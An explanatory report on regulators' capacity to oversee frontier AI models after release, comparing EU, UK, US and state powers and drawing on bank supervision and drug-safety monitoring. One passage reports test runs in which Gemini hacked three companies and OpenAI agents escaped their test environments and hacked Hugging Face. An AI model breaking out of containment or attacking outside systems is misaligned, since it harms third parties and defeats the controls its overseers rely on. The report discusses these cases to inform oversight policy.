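# Regulators' technical capacity to oversee frontier AI models after deployment

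## Oversight after release and who carries it out

Post-market surveillance means collecting and assessing evidence about a product's effects after its release. Drug regulators have done it for decades. Public authorities in the European Union and California now have legal duties to do something similar for the most capable AI models, and authorities in New York and Illinois will have such duties from the start of 2027. To carry them out, an authority needs staff, skills, data, access, equipment and money, which together make up its regulatory capacity. How much capacity it needs depends on what AI models are like as products and on what it can force companies to hand over.

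### Models, providers and products

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. Its provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose that status without changing. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classes the most capable general-purpose models as models with systemic risk and puts extra safety duties on their providers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale dangers those duties address, including chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights and loss of human control over models.

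Most people use a model through a product such as a chatbot, a coding tool or an airline's customer service line. The product's developer adds instructions, connects databases and decides what to filter out, so two products built on the same model can behave quite differently. A single fault in a model can also appear in hundreds of products made by unconnected developers.

EU law roughly divides oversight between general-purpose models and the products built on them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the models' providers. For the AI Act's bans and transparency rules, the Commission explains, the office also covers products that a model's provider builds itself and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee most other products, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the systems that EU institutions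 use. If a Spanish insurer builds a claims assistant on an American company's model, and the assistant manipulates customers in a way the Act forbids, a Spanish authority is responsible for overseeing the assistant, while the AI Office oversees the model. Someone has to work out whether the fault lies in the assistant or the model, and neither authority starts with all the evidence.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

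Providers test their models before release, and third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test models or investigate incidents) examine some of them too. But the model in use can differ from the one that was tested. A provider may update a model several times without changing the product's name. It may also give the model a web browser, an email account or the ability to run code, so a mistake that would previously have affected only the model's text can lead to a harmful action.

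People also find uses that nobody tested. Older safety standards start from a product's intended use, which is reasonable for products such as kettles and pacemakers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that most AI standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones. They consider methods for anticipating misuse immature, especially for frontier systems, because what such a system can do depends on its context, the wording of the request, attached tools and surrounding software. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

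Scale is a separate difficulty, and it would remain even if the model never changed and nobody ever surprised its makers. Suppose a provider runs 30,000 test conversations and sees no failure. Let *p* be the chance that any one conversation fails, and *n* the number of tests. The chance of a completely clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

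(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a model shows no failures in 30,000 tests, the statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of about 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce about 100,000 failures.

The bound is only an upper limit. The test results would look the same if the true rate were far lower, or zero. More testing lowers the bound, but it takes a very large number of conversations. To lower it from 100,000 possible failures to 1,000, the provider needs 3 million clean conversations. Getting it down to one takes 3 billion, which is more than all the use that the tests were supposed to clear.

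All of this assumes that the provider's 30,000 test conversations resemble a random sample of the billion still to come, that they are independent of one another, and that testers recognise every failure. The first assumption is the shakiest. If a model fails only in very long exchanges with people in distress, and the test set has no such exchanges, then 30,000 tests without a failure put no limit on how often the model fails in them. Imperfect recognition has a smaller effect. If testers catch half of the failures, the bound doubles to 1 in 5,000.

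The error can also run in the other direction. Many testers deliberately search for failures, and finding none after a determined search is more reassuring than finding none in ordinary chat. But that result is hard to convert into a failure rate, because nobody knows how much more often a tester's worst prompts cause failures than everyday prompts do.

If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, then after release a product with a million conversations a day will produce about a hundred failures a day. These failures provide the evidence that testers lacked before release, but it is mostly in the records of the companies that run the products, and the regulator has to find out about it.

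### What counts as deployment

An authority that oversees models after deployment has to know when deployment begins. A workable definition is that a provider deploys a model when it lets anyone use it for real work rather than for testing.

**Public release** is the easy case. It covers a chatbot that anyone can open, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model, and a model whose files anyone can download. When the files can be downloaded, most of the use happens on computers that the provider cannot see, so the provider's records contain little information about it.

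A **limited release** also counts as deployment, because the partners who receive the model can use it for real work. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, it offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company's announcement and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Twelve days with a few partners generate much less use than a public launch, so a rare failure may well not show up, by the same arithmetic that applies to tests above.

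**Use inside the company** also meets the definition. If engineers use an unreleased model to write the code that runs their company's services, its mistakes have real consequences even though no customer has used the model. The AI Act's duties, by contrast, apply to models on the EU market. Recital 97 excludes a model that its maker uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company can therefore use a model internally for months before the law treats it as being on the market.

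Models that reach outside systems during testing are hard to classify. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two cases from this year. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run, and OpenAI's agents (models that take actions on their own) escaped their closed test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. These runs were tests, so they do not meet the definition of deployment, but they affected real companies.

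It seems better to keep the definition of deployment and not wait for deployment to begin oversight. If the definition were broadened to cover such cases, a test would become a deployment halfway through, depending on what the model did. An authority that oversaw only deployed models would have missed some of the incidents that most alarmed governments in 2026.

### Who can compel and who has to ask

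The authorities differ most in whether a provider can refuse them. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Authority | What it can compel | What rests on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents and information (AI Act, Article 91); access to a model for evaluation, including source code (Article 92); risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | Signing the Code of Practice; structured dialogue; offers of commitments, which the Commission can then make binding |
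| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing by statute when the government founded it in 2023 | Access to models and joint testing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed | No power of its own to demand a model or records | Access to models and information about them |
| US agencies acting under the June 2026 executive order | Nothing under the order's framework for frontier models | Early access to models, for up to 30 days |
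| California: Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General (SB 53) | Reports of critical safety incidents; penalties through the courts | Information beyond what the law requires |
| New York: Department of Financial Services and Attorney General (RAISE Act, from the start of 2027) | Incident reports; penalties through the courts | Information beyond what the law requires |
| Illinois: state authorities under SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Incident reports | Information beyond what the law requires |

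The EU has the broadest powers to oversee models after release. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office can use them in stages. It begins with a request for information, a formal demand for a provider's documents or answers. If the reply is inadequate, or if the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, issues an alert about a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. If it then finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to fix the problem and, at the extreme, to take the model off the market. The maximum fine for a company of Alphabet's size would exceed €9 billion.

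The office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with a provider before it asks for access to a model, and again before it requires measures. In the later dialogue, the provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, but Christoph notes that providers who decline to sign it, Meta being the most prominent, can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Cooperation in Europe is thus partly a way to avoid compulsion. The office gained these powers only on 2 August 2026 and has since opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident.

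The American state laws have narrower requirements and rely mainly on incident reports for oversight after release. The state receives a report only after a developer recognises that an event meets the legal definition. The three laws use nearly the same definition but set different deadlines. Federal law has no clear equivalent. Fischer and Presta find no US law that plainly requires a company to report that its model has broken out of a test.

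The British and American institutes are testing bodies rather than regulators. The American one belongs to the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring it more money and attention.

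### The June executive order and the September accord

The US government made two further attempts at oversight in 2026, and both depend on developers' consent, at least formally. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, required several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government early access to such a model. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) allows access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. That period ends with the planned release to partners, not the public release, although people often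 describe it simply as 30 days before release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order offers little for post-market surveillance, since its framework covers cyber capabilities before release and does not call for incident reports or usage data afterwards. The framework's details are also secret. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported for Reuters that a White House official said on 3 August that the tests were final but did not say how the government would report results or what it would measure. The administration still had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

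Whether "voluntary" is the right word is disputed. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that the two episodes and the secret framework amount to a licensing system in practice. Adam Conner wrote both that article and the October one, so they give the view of a single, hostile critic. Still, the events support much of his case, because it is hard to call a request voluntary when the government has just ended public access to two of a competitor's models. In June the government showed that it could keep a model from the public, which is different from being able to find out how a model behaves after release.

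The second attempt came on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that sets out four layers of checks on the companies. Among them are independent oversight at board level and reviews by evaluators from outside the company. The pact mentions possible future laws or regulations but proposes none. Trump called it "morally binding", which means courts will not enforce it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

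Outside auditors could produce the kind of evidence regulators lack, if the audits are serious and somebody in government reads them. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. If one of the six companies skipped its audits, the public would probably find out only from the company, an evaluator or a leak.

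## Legal power, capacity and will

Besides legal powers, an authority needs the means to use them and officials willing to use them on companies that will object. Bank supervisors have worried about this for much longer than AI regulators have. Much of their thinking goes back to *The Making of Good Supervision* (Elliott, Narain and colleagues, 2010), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper written after the 2008 financial crisis. Most countries had gone into the crisis with broadly the same banking rules, but their supervisors had applied them differently.

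The paper attributes good supervision to ability and will. Ability includes legal authority, resources, organisation and working relations with other agencies. Will means being ready to intrude on a bank's decisions, question common wisdom and make unpopular choices. In *It's Hip to Be Square*, Viñals (2010) wrote that supervisors must resist "collective euphoria" and be prepared to "say no".

An authority's ability to oversee AI can usefully be divided into legal power and regulatory capacity, because different people have to fix shortfalls in each. **Legal power** is what the law permits an authority to do, and only lawmakers can extend it. **Regulatory capacity** is the staff, equipment and other resources that let the authority use that power. **Will** is the readiness to use both when that is costly or unpopular. A capacity gap is the difference between the work an authority's duties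 require and the work it can do.

The three categories overlap in places. A right to inspect a model is a legal power, but using it requires capacity, including a secure connection and an engineer who knows what to look for. Skilled staff also affect will, because an official who cannot follow a company's technical argument will probably hesitate to overrule it. *Good Supervision* (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the 2010 paper, lists skilled staff under both capacity and will.

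### Three hard cases

British fisheries inspectors in the early 2000s had trouble detecting breaches of fishing quotas. Fishing boats range over a wide area and land their catch at many places along the coast. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes how funding allowed inspectors to check only a very small share of vessels and landings. The quota system therefore relied on skippers to report their own catches, and under-reporting was extensive. The National Audit Office considered the number of undetected breaches "impossible to determine". Heavier penalties would have done little to help, because inspectors could not tell which skippers to penalise. An AI regulator that relies on providers to report their own incidents has a similar problem, since a month without reports may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody reported it.

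The American testing centre in the Commerce Department could easily find a problem it has no legal power to correct. If its engineers found that a released model gives usable help with making a nerve agent, they could tell the company or other officials, but they could not themselves demand records or order a fix. Hiring more engineers would not change that. Swiss bank supervisors had a similar problem before the forced sale of Credit Suisse in 2023. They lacked the power to restrict payouts to shareholders when a bank failed to fix weaknesses in its governance, as Adrian and colleagues note.

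Inaction is hardest to interpret from outside when an authority has the legal power to act. Bank supervisors use the term "forbearance" for delay or restraint in acting on a known problem. US supervisors had identified several of the weaknesses at the American banks that failed in March 2023 but did not press for repairs in time. Their delay could reflect a lack of will, a lack of capacity or both, since official reviews found that a shortage of resources had made examinations of at least one of the banks slower and worse.

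The AI Act leaves plenty of room for this third case. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act explicitly requires authorities to respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, a product in a sensitive use such as education or the courts. When the incident involves a model with systemic risk, the Commission decides whether to intervene.

Banking offers some evidence of how common each shortage is. The IMF (2010) reported that more than a third of 120 country assessments found unmet standards in several areas, and it blamed both ability and will. Adrian and colleagues reviewed 60 assessments from 2012 to mid-2023 and found that the most common institutional weakness was too little independence from government, followed by a lack of resources. Assessors raised concerns about missing or poor data in nearly two thirds of the assessments,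 found serious weaknesses in the framework for corrective action in about a third, and found delays in acting in a fifth. One country can appear in all of these groups.

Research on AI regulators is much further behind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records which bodies exist and what their mandates are, but leaves their staff, budgets and technical ability to future work. Counting bodies can mislead, because an authority that a government has not yet designated cannot back up the others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the EU's institutional resilience as adequate because many bodies share the work, yet it also reports that only 3 of 27 member states had designated both of their required national authorities by early 2025.

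### Six steps from a harm to a working fix

Overseeing a single case involves six steps, each with its own needs. Two kinds of data come up repeatedly. Near-miss data cover events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Exposure data measure how much people use a product, and an authority needs them to turn a count of harms into a rate.

| Step | Task | Staff | Access | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
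| Detect | Notice a possible harm | Analysts who look for patterns in reports | Reporting channels from providers, users, hospitals and police | Incident reports, near misses, exposure data |
| Attribute | Find out whether the model, the product or the user caused it | Engineers who can reproduce a failure | The exact model version, with the product's instructions and tools | Logs of the event, history of updates |
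| Assess | Estimate how serious and how frequent the harm is | Model evaluators and specialists in the harm, such as biologists | The model with and without its safeguards, and computing power to test it | Test results, exposure data |
| Decide | Choose a response, including none | Lawyers, economists, senior officials | The provider's answers and proposals | The case file, likely costs of a restriction to users |
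| Compel | Make the provider carry out the decision | Case handlers and litigators | Courts and partner authorities | Evidence that can survive an appeal, turnover figures |
| Verify | Check that the fix works | Engineers who need not take the provider's word | The corrected model as people use it | Incident rates before and after |

Baldwin and Black divide the work differently, into five tasks: detecting breaches, developing responses, enforcing them, assessing the results and modifying the approach. Their scheme describes how regulators learn across a whole regime. The six steps follow a single case, and they include attribution as a separate step because many companies can contribute to an AI product.

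Suppose an AI agent deletes a clinic's appointment records. The model's provider can see the requests that reached its model, the agent's developer knows what instructions and tools it added, and the clinic knows what it lost. Providers must report serious incidents where they can establish a causal link to their model or system. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link is hard to establish when several components contribute. A provider that cannot establish it may decide that it has nothing to report, in which case the authority never learns of the incident.

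Many tests of frontier models measure what a model can do, often as a benchmark score, but provide much less information about how likely that ability is to lead to harm. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that governments need tests for each step from capability to harm to audit AI companies effectively.

Even where the law is strong, a regulator may need other authorities to compel a company. The Commission can fine a company, but it needs help from national authorities to use physical coercion, such as forcing entry to an office. Verification is the easiest step to neglect, because by then everyone regards the case as closed. The IMF staff wanted supervision to be "conclusive" for this reason, and Viñals lists following up among the five marks of a good supervisor.

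A case has to pass every step, so modest weaknesses compound. If each of the six steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting from harm to a working fix is 0.9^6, or about 53%. If detection succeeds only 20% of the time and the other steps stay at 90%, the chance falls to about 12%. Perfecting all five later steps would then raise it only to 20%. The model is crude because officials can retry a step, but it explains why an authority that mostly misses incidents gains little from hiring more litigators.

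### A simple model of delay

Cases also have to wait. Let *λ* be the average number of new cases a month and *μ* the number a team can close in a month when it always has work. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its closure is

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

If a team can close 10 cases a month, the average case takes half a month when 8 arrive each month and two months when 9.5 arrive. A 19% increase in workload therefore quadruples the delay. If more than 10 arrive each month, the backlog and the average delay keep growing. With 12 arriving, the backlog grows by about 24 cases a year.

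This is because cases arrive unevenly. In a quiet week the team runs out of work, and it cannot save the idle hours for a busy week. The closer the average workload comes to the most the team can handle, the less spare time it has to clear the backlog from busy weeks.

By the same formula, if the team facing 9.5 cases a month hires enough people to close 12, the average time falls from two months to 0.4. For a team facing 8 cases, the same hires would cut the average by only a quarter of a month. Extra staff therefore reduce delays most in an office that is close to its limit.

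The model assumes that:

- cases arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate;
- handling times vary widely around a fixed average (an exponential distribution);
- the team works on one case at a time, in order of arrival, and abandons none;
- the figures are long-run averages.

Real oversight violates all four assumptions. One fault in a widely used model can produce hundreds of reports in a week, and such clusters make delays longer than the formula predicts. Sorting cases by urgency speeds up the serious ones but delays the rest. Officials can also keep the queue short by closing files without much investigation, which makes the delay figures look excellent while the harm continues. A new office with no backlog could take years to reach the two-month average, so a good first year does not prove that it has enough staff.

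Legal requirements can also lengthen the queue of cases. Adrian and colleagues list long procedures and a heavy burden of proof among the reasons bank supervisors act late. Both add hours to each case, so the same team closes fewer. The workload also depends on the number of companies. Caputo warns that regulators would have to cover more ground if more developers reached the frontier, and suggests automated evaluations as one way to hold down the cost. These would speed up assessment if they were good enough, although a person would still have to decide what to do about the results.

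### What a possible fine is worth

Much of enforcement is meant to work on companies that never receive a penalty. In the simplest account of deterrence, a company compares what it gains from a breach with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The AI Act's fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, with a 1 in 20 chance, is worth

3% × 1/20 = 0.15% of turnover

For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, and a 1 in 20 chance of paying it amounts to an expected fine of €15 million. If the provider can save €30 million by skimping on safety work, the fine alone does not make compliance cheaper until the chance of a penalty reaches 1 in 10. The legislature fixed the maximum fine, but the AI Office can influence the chance of a penalty, which depends on how many cases get through detection, attribution and the later stages of enforcement.

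The calculation assumes that the provider knows the odds, cares only about the average outcome and always pays the maximum. It also leaves out bad publicity, lost customers and the Commission's power to take a model off the market, which could easily cost more than any fine. Some companies would do the safety work anyway. Baldwin and Black observe that competition or an industry's culture often influences companies' behaviour more than regulators do. In a race to release models, though, competition may well discourage safety work.

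In responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1992, officials begin with persuasion and move up to warnings, penalties and finally the loss of a licence if a company does not cooperate. The AI Office's sequence of dialogue, requests and orders looks broadly similar. Persuasion works better when the company believes that tougher measures will follow if it refuses, so an office with too few staff to run a contested case may also be less persuasive. Baldwin and Black add that when a risk is potentially catastrophic, officials may need to start with the more severe measures instead of moving up one stage at a time. They would then need enough staff for a major case from the first day.

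### The argument and its rivals

The case that capacity gaps weaken enforcement has five premises:

1. To correct a breach, an authority usually has to complete all six steps.
2. Each step uses staff time, access or data, and the authority has a limited supply.
3. When the work exceeds the supply, officials delay cases, drop them or handle them superficially.
4. Cases that officials delay, drop or skimp on lead to fewer corrections and penalties.
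5. Providers take less care when they expect fewer corrections and penalties.

The first four support the conclusion that an authority with a capacity gap corrects fewer breaches. The fifth is needed for the larger claim that more breaches then occur.

The first premise has exceptions, because a provider may fix a fault as soon as somebody points it out. The second and third are close to arithmetic. The fourth depends on which cases the office drops, since it loses little by dropping only trivial complaints. The fifth is the weakest, because a provider that fears a scandal or a lawsuit may take just as much care whether or not the regulator is busy.

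Even if every premise holds, a particular authority may have failed to act for another reason, such as weak law. If weak law is the cause, the authority's files should contain finished analyses and legal advice that it had no power to proceed, and action should pick up after the law changes, without any new hiring. If a lack of capacity is the cause, the files should show work that nobody began or finished, delays should lengthen as cases accumulate, and hiring should shorten them without any change in the law.

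**Industry influence** should leave a more selective pattern, in which the best-connected companies get the gentlest treatment and managers soften staff recommendations after meeting with them. It can also shape the rules while they are being drafted. Gardhouse and colleagues cite complaints that several leading American providers had privileged access in the late stages of drafting the EU's Code of Practice. If those complaints are right, a gap in the Code that looks like weak law could be an indirect result of industry influence.

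Political pressure is more likely to show in the timing of cases. If cases against American providers stalled during trade talks while those against European providers moved ahead, a shortage of engineers would be a poor explanation. Internal records of who stopped a case, and when, would be better evidence than any public statement.

These causes are hard to separate partly because one can produce another. Adrian and colleagues observe that tight budgets often reflect a supervisor's lack of independence. A government that does not want vigorous enforcement can keep the office small without interfering in any case. The capacity gap is then real, and more staff would help, but the people who would have to fund them prefer the gap. Drug and bank regulators have decades of records that could be used for these comparisons, though staffing, law and politics often changed together in those fields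 too.

### The objection that more staff means more paperwork

A bigger authority may simply generate more documents. New officials send more requests, and providers assign people to answer them, possibly engineers who would otherwise be working on safety. The AI Act is fairly vulnerable to this. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that it relies largely on reports from before a model reaches the market, which can be accurate when written and still miss what happens in use. The Code of Practice also lets providers choose the measures they consider appropriate and justify the choice, so a large staff could spend years reviewing those justifications.

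*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment in India that supports the objection. The researchers worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly selected group of industrial plants, and the plants' compliance rose only slightly. A regulator that had doubled its inspections without running an experiment would probably have reported a great success.

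The result was probably weak because inspectors, when left to choose, concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. They visited some of these up to ten times a year, and half of all plants less than once. Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. They also find that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

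Additional capacity can do very little if it goes to the wrong step, and for this regulator better information was one of the things worth spending on. The result may not fully apply to AI. An inspector can measure what comes out of a factory chimney, but a model's worst behaviour may appear only in rare conversations. Information therefore seems more valuable to an AI regulator, but also more expensive to get.

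If the AI Office doubled its safety staff, it would almost certainly send more requests for information, and it could easily publish how many it sent. It would be more useful to publish how often a failure recurs, per million conversations, after the provider has declared it fixed. To calculate that rate, the office would need exposure data from the provider and engineers of its own to check the fix.

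## How drug regulators detect harm after approval

Drug regulators have worked without proper exposure data for about sixty years. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide, a sedative many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The scheme relies on spontaneous reporting, in which doctors and patients tell the authorities when they suspect a medicine has done harm. Many countries now run similar schemes.

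Regulators need these reports because trials before approval are too small to reveal rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none of them develops liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) adds that trials run for limited periods and enrol a limited range of patients, so they can miss harms that are slow to appear.

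### From the clinic to the database

According to *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug safety monitoring in the EU, people should report a suspected side effect even if the cause is unclear or the leaflet already lists it. Suppose a doctor treats a woman for liver failure six weeks after she started a new arthritis drug. She also drinks a fair amount and takes paracetamol, so the doctor is very unsure whether the drug is the cause. The EMA still wants the doctor to report it.

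A doctor in France who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient can report it to the French medicines agency or to the manufacturer. The report must identify a patient, a reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Whichever organisation receives it must forward it to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and within 90 days if it is not. In the United States, manufacturers send an expedited report only when a reaction is serious and the drug's label does not already describe it, according to Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*.

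EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports on marketed medicines in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Companies sent 86% and national authorities the rest. Companies often pass on what a doctor or patient told them, so these shares are a poor guide to who noticed the problem. European patients and consumers were the original source of 113,300 reports, 11% fewer than in 2024.

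Somebody then has to translate the doctor's words into standard terms. Regulators use MedDRA, a medical dictionary whose terms range from whole organ systems to very specific descriptions. Analysts usually screen at the second most specific level, which EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends as a good balance between finding real reactions and avoiding false alarms. Coding matters most when there are few reports. If three doctors see the same illness and their reports are coded as "hepatic failure", "acute hepatic failure" and "hepatic necrosis", a screen that requires three reports under one term will miss it. Analysts can therefore group terms that a doctor could not reliably tell apart without a specialist's help. Medicine names need similar work, and in 2025 EMA corrected them in 66,150 reports.

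The Lyon patient may also appear in the database several times, because her doctor, her pharmacist and the manufacturer can each report the same illness. If nobody notices, one case can look like three. Software looks for pairs of similar reports, and staff decide whether they describe the same patient. EMA assessed 202,820 such pairs in 2025 and created 106,666 master reports to merge duplicates, about twice as many as the year before. It attributes part of that increase to a more precise matching method, so people may not have sent in more duplicates.

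### The proportional reporting ratio

The database now has 1,000 reports about the arthritis drug, and 30 of them mention liver failure. Nobody knows how many people take the drug, so analysts can only ask whether 30 is a lot for a drug with 1,000 reports, not whether it is a lot for the number of people taking it.

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arthritis drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
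| All other drugs | 200 | 98,800 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = (30 / 1,000) / (200 / 99,000) = 3% / 0.202% ≈ 14.9

The share of reports that mention liver failure is therefore about 15 times as large for this drug as for the others. Comparing a drug's reports with those of all other drugs is called disproportionality analysis, and the PRR is one of several measures for it. Some alternatives use Bayesian statistics to adjust ratios based on very few reports towards 1.

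The usual screening thresholds come from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001). A drug and a reaction meet these thresholds if there are at least 3 reports, the PRR is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what analysts would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated, in which case a value of 4 or more would occur by chance slightly less than 1 time in 20. In the example, analysts would expect 2.3 reports of liver failure for the new drug, and chi-squared is about 338.

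Evans and colleagues tried the screen on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain, using data from 1996 to 1998. It produced 481 alerts, of which 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the illness being treated, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. The many known side effects are reassuring evidence that the screen can detect real harm, but reviewers have to sort through those alerts to find new problems.

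EMA now prefers to flag a pair when the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval exceeds 1, and usually also requires a minimum number of reports. For the arthritis drug, the interval runs from about 10 to 22, well above that threshold. A ratio of 2 based on only three reports would have a lower end of roughly 0.6 and would not be flagged.

EMA considers the choice of threshold more important than that of ratio. A low threshold produces more alerts than reviewers can handle and leaves them less time for the real ones, while a high threshold delays or prevents detection. The right threshold therefore depends partly on staffing, since an agency with fewer reviewers has to raise it or let alerts pile up.

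### Why a high ratio is neither a rate nor proof

A PRR of 14.9 does not show how often the drug causes liver failure. The 30 cases would be 3 per 1,000 users if 10,000 people had taken it and 1 per 100,000 if 3 million had, but the PRR would be the same. Likewise, a large number of reports does not show that a drug is dangerous. Humira, a widely used arthritis drug, had 662,612 reports in the American database when Lakhan searched it by product name. Lakhan warns that such totals depend on how many people take a drug, how long it has been on sale and how readily people report.

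Reports of other reactions, or about other drugs, can also change the ratio. Suppose a newspaper article about skin rashes prompts 1,000 extra reports of rash from users of the arthritis drug. Liver failure now accounts for 30 of the drug's 2,000 reports, and the ratio halves to 7.4, although the risk of liver failure is the same. Suppose instead that a well-known scandal over an older drug added 1,000 reports of liver failure to the rest of the database. The background share rises to 1.2%, and the new drug's ratio drops to 2.5. Statisticians call this masking, and they can reduce it by running the analysis within age groups or regions.

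The ratio also does not show what caused the liver failures. People with severe arthritis take many other medicines, some of which damage the liver. Still, researchers often publish disproportionality results as if they had measured a risk, which some call "pharmacovigilance syndrome", after the technical term for drug safety monitoring. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* treats the method as a first screen that needs a clinical review of the reported cases.

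### Reading the cases

That review is slow and depends on people with medical training. They first check whether the label already mentions liver failure. Then they read the doctors' accounts of each case to see whether the illness began a plausible time after the patient started the drug, whether the patient recovered on stopping and fell ill again on restarting, and whether anyone had tested for viral hepatitis. The Lyon case would be weak evidence by itself, because paracetamol and alcohol could explain it, but five cases in younger patients who took nothing else would be much stronger evidence.

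Missing details limit how well reviewers can assess reports. Lakhan found that 38.5% of the drug reports in the American database did not give the patient's age. Privacy rules also keep the written accounts, often the most useful part of a report, out of the public files, so outside researchers have trouble checking how the regulator interpreted them.

If the cases hold up, the reviewers have a signal, meaning enough evidence of a new or changed link between a product and a harm to justify an investigation. EMA looks for signals in medicines that have a single EU-wide licence. National agencies cover the medicines that countries license individually, dividing up 1,695 active substances with a lead country for each.

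### The EU's committee and its decisions

The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which EMA hosts, reviews confirmed signals. Each member state nominates a member, and the European Commission appoints additional experts and representatives of patients and health professionals. The committee takes up a signal only after the member who leads on that medicine, or the lead country, confirms that it deserves attention. The committee then decides how urgent the signal is, typically asks the manufacturer for its data, and recommends what to do.

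The committee's mildest option is to keep monitoring the medicine. It can also recommend a new warning in the product information, a letter to doctors or a further study. For the most serious concerns, the Commission or a member state can start a referral, a full review of the medicine's benefits and risks that can lead to restrictions, suspension or withdrawal. The committee's recommendation then goes to a second body, either EMA's main medicines committee or a group of national agencies. The Commission makes the binding decision on EU-wide licences.

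EMA's figures for 2025 show how few reports lead to a change:

| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received on marketed medicines | 1,765,581 |
| Individual cases behind those reports | 1,132,706 |
| Potential signals that EMA staff reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Of these, signals that reached the committee | 33 |
| All signals the committee assessed, including 27 from national agencies | 60 |
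| Recommendations to change the product information | 26 |

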